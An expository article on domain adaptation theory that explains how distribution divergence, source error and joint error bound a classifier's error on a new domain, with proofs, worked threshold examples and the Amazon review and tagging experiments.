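# Domain adaptation bounds: how far distribution divergence predicts error on new data

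## The setting: a classifier trained on one distribution and used on another

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers trained on data from one distribution and used on data from another. It is needed when labels for the new data are hard to get. For example, a hospital may buy a new MRI scanner whose images differ from those used to train its disease-detection system, or a spam filter built from the email of many users may have to serve a new user who receives a different mix of messages. In both cases the new inputs are easy to collect, but a radiologist or the user would have to label them by hand.

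Classifying online product reviews as positive or negative is a small example, with the reviewer's star rating serving as the label. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, pointed out that people express approval and dislike differently for different kinds of product, and that labelling reviews for every kind is impractical. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) prints sample reviews in which a book reviewer praises the narrative and the dialogue, and a kitchen reviewer sends back a deep fryer because its lid no longer closes. A classifier trained only on book reviews would have seen few examples that link a faulty lid to a rating.

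In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015), a logistic regression (a classifier that adds up one learned weight per word) trained on Amazon book reviews misclassified 18.8% of kitchen reviews, compared with 9.5% when trained on labelled kitchen reviews. On book reviews, the error rate was 27.7% after training on kitchen reviews and 14.5% after training on labelled book reviews. The gap is much smaller for some pairs. A classifier trained on electronics reviews misclassified 11.0% of kitchen reviews, 1.5 percentage points more than the one trained on kitchen reviews.

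Pretraining on large collections of text has not removed the gap. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and tested them across four kinds of text. From source to target, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.12 when the target texts were film, product or hotel reviews. On tweets it fell by 0.24 for BERT and 0.27 for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa was the better model on the domain it was trained on. These results show that the problem also affects models newer than word-counting classifiers. However, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are small by 2026 standards, so the results do not measure how much the best current systems lose.

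### Domains, classifiers and error

Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution D over inputs and a labelling function f. An input x is what the classifier receives, which in their experiments is a review turned into counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. The input distribution, or marginal, gives the probability of each input without its label. The labelling function gives the probability that an input's correct label is 1 ("positive"). It can take values between 0 and 1 because two people may write the same words and award different stars. The source domain, with D_S and f_S, is where the training data come from. The target domain, with D_T and f_T, is where people use the classifier.

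Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, describe a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs and labels. In their definition, both domains have the same possible inputs and labels, and only the probabilities differ. The learner has labelled samples from the source domain and unlabelled samples (inputs alone) from the target domain.

A hypothesis h is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every input, which is to say a classifier. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers that the learning method may choose from. For a linear classifier on 1,600 counts, H contains every way of setting 1,600 weights and a threshold. The source error and the target error of h are

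ε_S(h) = average of |h(x) − f_S(x)| over inputs x drawn from D_S

ε_T(h) = average of |h(x) − f_T(x)| over inputs x drawn from D_T

Each is the probability that h gives the wrong label for an input drawn at random from the domain, with its true label drawn according to f. If f(x) is 0.8, h is wrong on that input with probability 0.2 when h(x) is 1 and 0.8 when h(x) is 0, so no classifier can do better than 0.2 there. The share of a finite labelled sample that h gets wrong is its empirical error, ε̂_S(h). The 18.8% above is an empirical target error, which could be computed only because the kitchen reviews in the experiment had star ratings to serve as labels.

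### Why source error carries over to fresh source data

Within one domain, a standard argument links a classifier's error on the training sample to its error on new data. If a classifier h is chosen before looking at any data, it is wrong on each review drawn independently from the source domain with probability ε_S(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result on averages of independent draws, bounds the probability that the classifier's error rate on n such reviews differs from ε_S(h) by more than a given amount. This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

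A learner, however, picks its classifier after seeing the data, and may pick one that merely got lucky. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every classifier in H at once, which one achieves by adding up the chances of failure over the whole class. For a finite class, Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the result as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

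ε_S(h) − ε̂_S(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. Take a million classifiers, 1,600 labelled reviews and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side comes to 0.074, so a classifier that errs on 10% of its training reviews errs on at most 17.4% of fresh book reviews, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 reviews the margin falls to 0.030. Linear classifiers are infinite in number, and for them a measure of the richness of the class replaces the count. The usual one is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way; for a linear classifier on 1,600 counts it is 1,601.

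The argument fails when the distribution changes, because Hoeffding's inequality compares an average with the expected value of that same average. If the reviews are drawn from D_S and labeled by f_S, that expected value is ε_S(h), so the inequality does not bound ε_T(h), as Kouw and Loog note. Collecting more book reviews therefore only makes the estimate of the error on book reviews more exact.

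A classifier's source error and target error can differ widely. Suppose a classifier is trained on book reviews and used on kitchen reviews. In both domains, it errs on 5% of the reviews that rely on general words such as "excellent" and on 40% of those that describe a defect. If 95% of book reviews are of the general sort, its source error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 6.75%. If half of the kitchen reviews describe defects, its target error is 22.5%, only because the mix of reviews differs. A change of distribution can also reduce error: if the target domain had no defect reviews, the target error would be 5%, below the source error.

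### Three ways in which a distribution can change

A joint distribution p(x, y) factors as either p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y). The term p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, is the labelling function in other notation. Researchers name the simple kinds of shift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a pollster who asks people on the main square whether the city is overpopulated. The sample includes too many people who live in the centre, but any given resident would give the same answer at home.

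Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule, p(y|x). In its pure form, p(x) stays the same. In another of Kouw and Loog's examples, a system predicts whether flu patients will have "complications", but the definition covers more outcomes at test time than in training, so the same patient record can receive a different label.

Label shift, or prior shift, is a change in how often each label occurs, p(y), while p(x|y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of a disease that prevention makes rarer while its clinical signs in patients stay the same.

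Label shift can alter the labelling function. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people. If 20% of patients are infected, two in three patients with fever have the disease, so "infected" is the better guess for them. If prevention cuts the infection rate to 2%, only 14% of patients with fever have the disease, and the better guess becomes "not infected", even though the illness is unchanged.

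The three kinds of shift affect unlabelled data differently. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, so it can be seen without labels. Pure concept shift leaves that distribution unchanged, so unlabelled data cannot reveal it, even though the error may rise to any level. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data, because estimating p(y|x) requires seeing inputs and labels together. Real changes may combine all three kinds.

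Differences between reviews of different products seem to be mostly covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues expect that a single good sentiment classifier exists for all products, one that gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight. But whether the shift counts as covariate shift depends on what the input includes. "It kept me awake all night" is praise in a review of a thriller and a complaint in a review of a refrigerator. The labelling rule is the same in both domains if the input includes the type of product, but it changes if the input is the sentence alone. Discarding information, for example by reducing a text to word counts, can therefore turn a covariate shift into a concept shift.

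### Overlap

Even under covariate shift, a learner can use source data to learn only about inputs that occur in the source domain. Overlap is the condition that every input possible in the target domain is also possible in the source domain. It is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling, as Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia mention in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper.

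Suppose a classifier for heart disease is trained on adults and used on infants, with age among its inputs. Two labelling functions could agree on every adult and give opposite answers for every infant. The adult data would fit both equally well, but a classifier that is right about every infant under one function would be wrong about every infant under the other. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) states formally that the source labelling rule is arbitrary where the source distribution has no mass. The change in the rule between domains therefore has no definite value there, and no sample from the source can determine one.

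Overlap depends on which inputs can occur, not on how often they do. A type of review that turns up once in 100,000 book reviews satisfies the condition, but a training set of 1,600 book reviews will almost always contain no examples of it.

### What the new inputs can show

If labels for the target domain were available, the classifier's error there could be estimated directly, without a theory. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 labelled kitchen reviews would be enough to estimate a fixed classifier's error to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Here the target inputs are available but their labels are not, so the question is what can be inferred about the error from the inputs alone.

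People often use a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training inputs, as a warning that a classifier may misclassify that input. The score might be the distance to the nearest training example, or the share of words in a review that never occurred in training. It needs no labels and applies to one input at a time, whereas a divergence compares two whole distributions. This use assumes that unfamiliar inputs are the ones the classifier gets wrong.

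In the experiments in *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation*, a visible difference between training and test inputs did not always harm a classifier. The paper's plots of word frequency suggest that reviews of family films use words differently from reviews of action films. Yet a logistic regression trained on action reviews misclassified only 13.6% of the family reviews, while one trained on family reviews misclassified 19.6%, probably because there were 3,402 action reviews to learn from and only 1,249 family ones. Word frequencies also differ greatly between email and text messages, and there a spam detector trained on email misclassified 80.4% of text messages, compared with 13.3% for one trained on text messages.

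Harkare and colleagues tested a more refined signal, which did no better. They measured how much the words a model relied on shifted from one domain to another, and compared this with the loss in F1. One version of the score correlated with the loss at 0.21 and another at 0.007, where 1 would be a perfect match. Four domains give only twelve ordered pairs, so the correlations are imprecise, but they don't support using the score as a predictor.

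### How to read an upper bound

Theoretical work addresses this question with upper bounds on the target error. The best-known bound adds the source error, half the HΔH-divergence (a distance between the two input distributions), and the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H attains. Ben-David and others developed it between 2006 and 2010 from a measure of divergence published in 2004. Later proofs, from 2010 to 2014, showed that unlabelled inputs cannot determine the target error without further assumptions.

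An upper bound B limits the target error from one side only. If B is 0.12, the classifier errs on at most 12% of target inputs. If B is 0.6, its error could be 55% or 3%, so a large B does not predict failure. Predicting failure would require a lower bound, an inequality of the form "the target error is at least A". For the same reason, upper bounds do not rank domains by error. A classifier with a bound of 0.3 on one target and 0.6 on another may have errors of 25% and 10%, respectively.

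A classifier's error is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. An upper bound of 1 or more is vacuous because it rules nothing out. With two classes, a bound between 0.5 and 1 rules out some error values but does not show that the classifier beats a coin toss.

Values of this size are common. Ben-David and colleagues warn that they have far too few reviews for the bound to give meaningful numbers. When they approximated it with apparel reviews as the target and book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance term alone was well above one half. In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation*, a logistic regression trained on book reviews had error rates between 16.8% and 22.1% on DVD, electronics and kitchen reviews.

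## 2004 to 2010: the bound with source error, divergence and joint error

The distance in the bound comes from research on detecting when the distribution of a data stream changes. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, describe a factory that tests the strength of its metal beams. The distribution of strengths may change while the number of defective beams stays constant. The factory would still want to know, since the change may be the first sign of a fault, or evidence that a new manufacturing technique works. At each step, their algorithm computes a distance between a fixed window of early measurements and a sliding window of recent ones, and it reports a change when the distance exceeds a limit.

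The most familiar distance is the L1 distance, or total variation. For two distributions D and D′ it is

d₁(D, D′) = 2 × the largest value of |Pr_D[B] − Pr_D′[B]| over all sets B of inputs

The L1 distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no input in common. Kifer and colleagues reject it for two reasons. The first is that it counts differences of no practical importance. Suppose one process produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another does the same but never produces a number whose ninth decimal digit is 5. Such numbers make up a tenth of the first process's output, so the L1 distance is 0.2.

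The second reason is that the distance may not be detectable from samples. Kifer and colleagues cite a proof by Batu and others (2000) that, for any test using fewer than about n^(2/3) samples, there are two distributions over n possible inputs that the test will probably fail to tell apart, even though their L1 distance is at least 1/3. For a million possible inputs, that is about 10,000 samples. For real-valued inputs, no finite number is enough for every pair.

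Kifer and colleagues compare the two distributions only on a family of sets that matter to the user, such as intervals of beam strength or rectangles on a map. Their A-distance is twice the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set in the family. If the family has a finite VC dimension, the distance between two samples approaches the distance between the distributions as the samples grow, at a rate that does not depend on how many inputs are possible.

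### A first bound with the L1 distance

Ben-David and colleagues open their 2010 paper's theory with a bound that still uses the L1 distance. For any classifier h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|

where the average runs over source inputs or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller value. The proof goes through an intermediate quantity, the error that h would make on source inputs if they carried the target domain's labels. Replacing the source labels with target labels changes the error by at most the average difference between the two labelling functions. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs then changes it by at most d₁. (Half of d₁ would be enough, because the probability of any one set of inputs differs between the domains by at most that.) Under covariate shift the labelling functions agree and the last term is zero.

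The authors criticize this bound on two grounds, both following Kifer and colleagues. Finite samples do not give an accurate estimate of d₁ for arbitrary distributions, so nobody can compute the bound. The bound is also larger than necessary, because d₁ takes the worst case over all sets of inputs, while a classifier from a limited class can be wrong only on certain sets. For example, if a classifier labels a number 1 when it lies below some threshold, the set of numbers it gets wrong cannot be exactly those whose ninth decimal digit is 5.

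### Divergences that depend on the hypothesis class

The H-divergence is the A-distance for the family of sets that classifiers in H can pick out:

d_H(D, D′) = 2 × the largest value of |Pr_D[h(x) = 1] − Pr_D′[h(x) = 1]| over all h in H

The H-divergence is never larger than d₁, and it can be estimated from samples when H has a finite VC dimension. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) used it to bound the target error when both domains share one labelling rule.

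Their proof contained a slip. It needs to compare how often two classifiers disagree in the source domain with how often they disagree in the target domain, and the region where two classifiers disagree is usually not one that a single classifier in H can pick out. Thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, for instance, disagree on the interval between them, and no single threshold marks off that interval alone. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, corrected the proof a year later. They replaced H with the class HΔH, which contains one function for every pair h, h′ from H, equal to 1 where the two disagree and 0 where they agree. The HΔH-divergence is

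d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 × the largest value of |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]| over all pairs h, h′ in H

The HΔH-divergence can be twice the H-divergence. Suppose the source inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, while half of the target inputs lie below 0.2 and the other half above 0.8. A single threshold can separate at most half of the target inputs from the source inputs, so the H-divergence for threshold classifiers is 1. Classifiers with thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7 disagree on every source input and on no target input, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, its maximum.

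For the two processes that differ only in the ninth decimal digit, the HΔH-divergence for threshold classifiers is two billionths, while the L1 distance is 0.2. If the source domain had only even ninth digits and the target domain only odd ones, the domains would share no inputs and the L1 distance would be 2, but the HΔH-divergence would still be a few billionths. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019) states more generally that a restrictive class may give a small divergence even when the domains do not overlap. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that one classifier from H works well on both domains.

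The joint error expresses that assumption. Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error. Then

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

### The proof

The bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ for every h in H

Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same on a target input. The proof needs two facts. One is the triangle inequality for classification error: for any three labelling functions, ε(f₁, f₂) ≤ ε(f₁, f₃) + ε(f₃, f₂). It holds because if f₁ and f₂ give an input different labels, f₃ cannot match both. The other fact is that |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH for any two classifiers in H, which follows at once from the definition of the divergence. The steps are then:

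1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*). This is the triangle inequality in the target domain, with h* between h and the true labels.
2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)|. A number is at most another number plus the gap between them.
3. |ε_T(h, h*) − ε_S(h, h*)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH, because h and h* both belong to H.
4. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). This is the triangle inequality in the source domain, with the true labels between h and h*.
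5. Adding up gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

Step 3 holds for all pairs in H at once, so the bound also covers a classifier that the learner picked after seeing the data. The drawback is that step 3 replaces the relevant pair, h and h*, with the worst pair in the class.

The joint error λ appears in the bound because the proof uses h* as its middle term. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that the proof can use the true labelling functions instead. The bound then contains the disagreement between f_S and f_T in place of λ, as in the first bound. But step 3 would have to compare h with f_T, and the HΔH-divergence covers that comparison only if f_T belongs to H. This is unlikely to hold exactly for word-counting classifiers of reviews, whereas h* belongs to H by definition.

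### A worked example with thresholds

Let H be the classifiers that label a number x as 1 when x is below some threshold t. The source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the target inputs are uniform on [0.2, 1]. In both domains the correct label is 1 below 0.5, and the learned threshold is 0.52.

The learned classifier is wrong on inputs between 0.5 and 0.52. That interval holds 2% of the source inputs, so the source error is 0.02. The target inputs cover a range of length 0.8, which makes them 1.25 times as dense in that interval, so the target error is 0.025.

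Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so the divergence depends on the interval whose probability differs most between the domains. That interval runs from 0 to 0.2 and contains 20% of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.2. The threshold 0.5 belongs to H and makes no errors in either domain, so λ is 0. The bound is 0.02 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.22, almost nine times the true target error.

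All of the excess comes from step 3. The learned threshold and the best one disagree on 2% of source inputs and 2.5% of target inputs, a gap of 0.005. Using that gap in place of 0.2 would make the bound exactly 0.025. The divergence comes from a different pair, with thresholds at 0 and 0.2, that is irrelevant to this problem. But computing the smaller gap requires knowing the best threshold.

In this example the bound is at least 0.2 even for a perfect classifier, but no smaller bound would hold in general, as swapping the two domains shows. Suppose the source inputs are uniform on [0.2, 1], the target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the correct label is 0 everywhere. A classifier that predicts 1 below 0.2 and 0 above it makes no errors on the source but is wrong on 20% of the target. The source error and joint error are 0 and the divergence is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2, which equals the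 true target error.

The HΔH-divergence is the same in both cases because it does not depend on which domain is the source, but the risk is very different. A target that covers only part of the source's range contains no unfamiliar inputs, while a target that extends beyond it contains inputs for which there are no source data. The overlap condition, unlike the divergence, distinguishes these two cases.

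### What a large joint error rules out

If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a learner then cannot hope to find a good target classifier by minimising source error. Blitzer and colleagues point out in a footnote that the source data may still be informative. In their example, the source label is 1 exactly when the target label is 0. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. Someone who knew the labels were reversed could still train a classifier on the source data and flip its predictions to get a good target classifier.

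A learner cannot estimate λ from unlabelled data, because λ depends on the target labels. In ordinary learning, a poor choice of H produces a high training error, but in domain adaptation it may not. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the labelling function can agree with some classifier in H on all the source data and still be far from every classifier in H on the target. They believed that this does not happen in realistic problems when H is rich enough, since the labelling rule for tasks like tagging words is about equally simple in both domains. The theorem does not support this belief, which is a judgement about the tasks they had in mind. Proofs from 2010 onwards examined whether a learner can succeed without a small λ or without a small divergence.

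### How the choice of classifiers moves two terms at once

Enlarging H adds candidates for h*, so λ cannot rise, and adds pairs of classifiers, so the divergence cannot fall. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes the richness of H as a way to control how finely the divergence separates two distributions. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) treats the bound as a trade-off among the accuracy of h, the complexity of H and the inability of H to detect the difference between the domains.

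*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) uses two small data sets to show how the divergence depends on the hypothesis class. In the first, the source and target points lie well apart, and both a linear and a curved boundary separate them perfectly. In the second, the points are mixed, and a linear boundary fails to separate the domains while a curved one does so fairly well. The divergence between these two mixed samples is therefore small for linear boundaries and much larger for curved ones.

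A numerical example shows both movements. Ten strips of equal width divide the range from 0 to 1. Source inputs are uniform over the whole range, and target inputs are uniform over the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth strips. The correct label is 1 for inputs below 0.5 or above 0.9.

| Class H | Half the divergence | λ | Lowest source error in H | Lowest value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
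| One threshold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Label 1 on at most two intervals | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All possible classifiers | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best single threshold is 0.5, which misclassifies the last strip, where 10% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs fall. Any two single-threshold classifiers disagree on one interval, whose probability differs by at most 0.1 between the domains. Classifiers with two intervals can represent the correct rule, so λ falls to 0, but two of them can disagree on four of the target's strips, which hold 80% of target inputs and 40% of source inputs. The divergence term rises by as much as λ falls, so the bound is lower for the richer class only because its source error is lower.

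In the last row, the class can represent every function, so the divergence equals the L1 distance. The bound is then the same as the first one and has the same problem: samples are not enough to estimate the distance.

### Estimating the divergence by training a domain classifier

To estimate the H-divergence, one trains a classifier to tell the domains apart. Take equally large unlabelled samples from both domains, mark each input "source" or "target", and look for the classifier in H that predicts these marks with the fewest errors. If it assigns "target" to a share a of the source sample and a share b of the target sample, its error is (a + 1 − b)/2. So 1 − 2 × error equals b − a, which is the difference in how often the classifier gives that answer in the two samples. The classifier with the smallest error therefore has the largest difference, and

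estimated d_H = 2 × (1 − 2 × smallest error)

provided that H also contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. A domain classifier that does no better than chance has an error of 0.5 and gives a divergence of 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6 and perfect separation gives 2. In the threshold example, the best rule assigns inputs below 0.2 to the source and everything else to the target. It is wrong on 80% of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, 40% overall, so the formula gives 0.4. Half of that is the 0.2 in the bound.

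In practice the estimate comes out too low, for two reasons. First, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for it is known, so Ben-David and colleagues minimise a smooth substitute for the error. The classifier they get may make more errors than the best one. Second, the bound requires the HΔH-divergence, which is at least as large as the H-divergence that the method estimates. An upper bound on the target error needs an upper bound on the divergence, but this procedure gives a lower one, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate may still be useful for ranking domains, but adding it to the source error does not give a guaranteed bound on the target error.

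### Tests on word tagging

The 2006 paper tested the theory on part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was the *Wall Street Journal*, with 100 tagged sentences, and the target was a collection of biomedical abstracts. The paper estimated the divergence from 500,000 unlabelled words in each domain.

They compared three ways of describing a word and its context to a linear classifier. The first was the original set of about 3 million yes-or-no features. The second compressed these features into 200 numbers with a random matrix. The third, structural correspondence learning, also produced 200 numbers, but based them on how often each of the other features occurs together with "pivot" features, which are frequent in both domains.

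| Description of the words | Training loss on the source | Estimated divergence (0 to 2) | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Ben-David and colleagues present these results as support for their bound, because the method with low values of both terms had the lowest error. The table also shows that the divergence alone is a poor guide to error. Random compression almost erased the difference between the domains but more than doubled the error, because it destroyed the information needed for tagging. With the original features, the divergence was 1.796, which corresponds to a domain classifier with only 5% error. Half of that divergence is added to the bound, raising it by 0.9, yet the tagger was still right on three words out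 of four. Structural correspondence learning cut the divergence by almost nine tenths and the tagging error by 3.7 percentage points. Three rows from one pair of domains cannot establish a general relation between the terms and the error, but they do show that a low divergence can accompany a high error.

### Tests on product reviews

The later papers used Amazon reviews of five kinds of product: apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen appliances and housewares. Each domain had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive, and the authors discarded three-star reviews. Apparel was always the target domain.

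The 2007 paper measured distance as 1 minus the average loss of a linear domain classifier. A distance of 0 means the domains are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. The distance to apparel was 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances. Blitzer and colleagues found that the more distant sources gave higher error on apparel reviews.

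This comparison of four sources with one target is the main evidence in these papers that the divergence tracks the loss from changing domains. The order agrees with intuition, because people return both kitchen appliances and clothes when they are faulty, while book reviewers rarely mention sizes or stitching. The comparison does not show how much a given distance increases error, or whether the order would hold for other targets. Later studies compared distances and errors over many more pairs of domains.

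Ben-David and colleagues left λ out of the calculation. Estimating it would have required the target error of h*, and hence many labelled apparel reviews, and they observe that anyone who had those would not need to adapt a classifier. They judged λ negligible for sentiment because one good classifier probably works for all products. This is plausible for reviews, but anyone applying the bound to a new task has to make the same judgement without being able to check it.

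### The cost of estimating from samples

Even with λ at zero and an exact method for finding the best domain classifier, the divergence between two samples is only an estimate of the divergence between the domains. The full theorem of 2010 adds a term for this. If H has VC dimension d and the learner has m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

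ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ

where d̂_HΔH is the divergence between the samples. The factor 2d appears because the authors take the VC dimension of HΔH to be at most twice that of H.

For the reviews, d is 1,601 and m′ is about 5,500. With δ = 0.05, the expression under the root is (2 × 1,601 × 9.31 + 3.69)/5,500, or 5.42. Its square root is 2.33, and four times that is 9.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this term alone makes the bound vacuous. The term would fall to 1 with about 727,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, and to 0.1 with about 98 million.

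The calculation supports the authors' warning that they had too little data for meaningful numbers. They still left the sampling term for the divergence out of their plots, reasoning that the unlabelled sample was large. By the theorem's formula, that sample was more than a hundred times too small to reduce the term even to 1. The term has to hold for every distribution and every pair of classifiers in the class, so the real estimation error on reviews was surely much smaller than 9.3, but the theorem doesn't show how much smaller. The plots therefore show an approximation that has a similar shape to the bound but carries no guarantee.

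### Adding some labelled target data

The same theory covers the case in which a learner has many labelled source examples and a few labelled target examples, such as a new email user who has begun to mark messages as spam. The learner can minimise a weighted error,

α × (error on the target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on the source examples)

with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 uses only source data, and setting it to 1 uses only target data.

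The choice of α trades two costs against each other. Weight on the source brings a bias, because the weighted error differs from the target error by up to (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ), and more source data do not reduce it. Weight on a small target sample brings noise, because a few examples then decide the result. If m is the total number of labelled examples and β the share that come from the target, the bound that Blitzer and colleagues plotted is approximately

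√( (C/m) × (α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) ) + (1 − α)ζ

where C stands for the complexity of H and ζ is the estimated distance between the domains.

By this expression, source data can become useless. If all the weight is on the m_T = βm target examples, moving a small weight w to the source lowers the first term by about w√(C/m_T) and raises the second by wζ. This lowers the total only if √(C/m_T) is larger than ζ, so once m_T reaches C/ζ², the best choice is to ignore the source, however large it is. With C = 1,600 and the distance of 0.715 between DVDs and apparel, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled apparel reviews. It is about 2,600 when the source is books and 14,200 when it is kitchen appliances, so a closer source stays useful with more target data.

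Plotted against α, the measured error on apparel reviews had roughly the same convex shape as the approximate bound, and the α that minimised the bound also gave a low test error. With more labelled apparel reviews, the best α moved towards 1. The formula could therefore be a reasonable guide for weighting two data sets. The figure of 3,130 depends on the approximation, which drops constants and logarithms from the theorem, sets λ to zero and uses a distance that underestimates the divergence.

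## From 2009: other distances and importance weights

The HΔH-divergence applies only to classifiers that answer 0 or 1. Many predictors give other kinds of answer, such as an estimate of how many stars a reviewer will award, and a guess of four stars is then a smaller mistake than a guess of one when the true rating is five. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore start from a loss L(y, y′), a number that measures how far apart two answers are. They define the discrepancy distance as

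disc(D_S, D_T) = the largest value of |average of L(h(x), h′(x)) over source inputs − the same average over target inputs| over all pairs h, h′ in H

If the loss is 1 for different answers and 0 for equal ones, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence. If the loss is the number of stars between two answers, the discrepancy is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in the average number of stars between two predictors' answers. The discrepancy does not depend on labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled samples. Mansour and colleagues bound the estimation error with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample. Because this complexity depends on the data, it can give a smaller sampling term than the VC dimension.

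### Comparison with the best target classifier

Mansour and colleagues also rearranged the bound. Let h_S* be the classifier in H with the smallest source error and h_T* the one with the smallest target error. Then, for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + disc(D_S, D_T) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*)

The proof starts with the triangle inequality, by which ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h, h_T*) + ε_T(h_T*). Measuring the disagreement between h and h_T* on source inputs instead of target inputs changes it by at most the discrepancy. By the triangle inequality again, ε_S(h, h_T*) is at most ε_S(h, h_S*) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*).

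The argument works for any symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. The number of stars between two answers obeys it, but the square of that number does not, because the squared loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared losses from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. For the squared loss, Mansour and colleagues prove separate results about particular training methods.

No learner choosing from H can get a target error below ε_T(h_T*), even with unlimited labelled target data. The other three terms therefore bound how much worse h is than the best target classifier in H. The joint-error bound, which uses λ, limits only the total target error.

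This matters when labels are noisy. Suppose the two domains are identical and the stars contradict the text in 20% of reviews, so that the best classifier in H has an error of 0.2. The joint-error bound for that classifier is 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.6, because λ includes the same noise once for each domain. The 2009 bound is 0.2, which is the true error. Mansour and colleagues note that a factor of 3 can also arise in realistic situations, especially when the labelling function is far from every classifier in H.

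The 2009 bound can also be looser than the joint-error bound. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in both domains and H contains two classifiers, A and B, which disagree on 20% of inputs and are both right on the rest. Of those 20 percentage points, A is right on 19 in the source domain and 9 in the target domain. A then has a source error of 0.01 and a target error of 0.11, while B has 0.19 and 0.09. For A, the joint-error bound is 0.01 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.13. The 2009 bound is 0.09 + 0 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.29, because A, the best source classifier, and B, the best target classifier, make their mistakes on different inputs. Mansour and colleagues call the two bounds incomparable in general, but in every case they work through, their bound is tighter or the two are equal.

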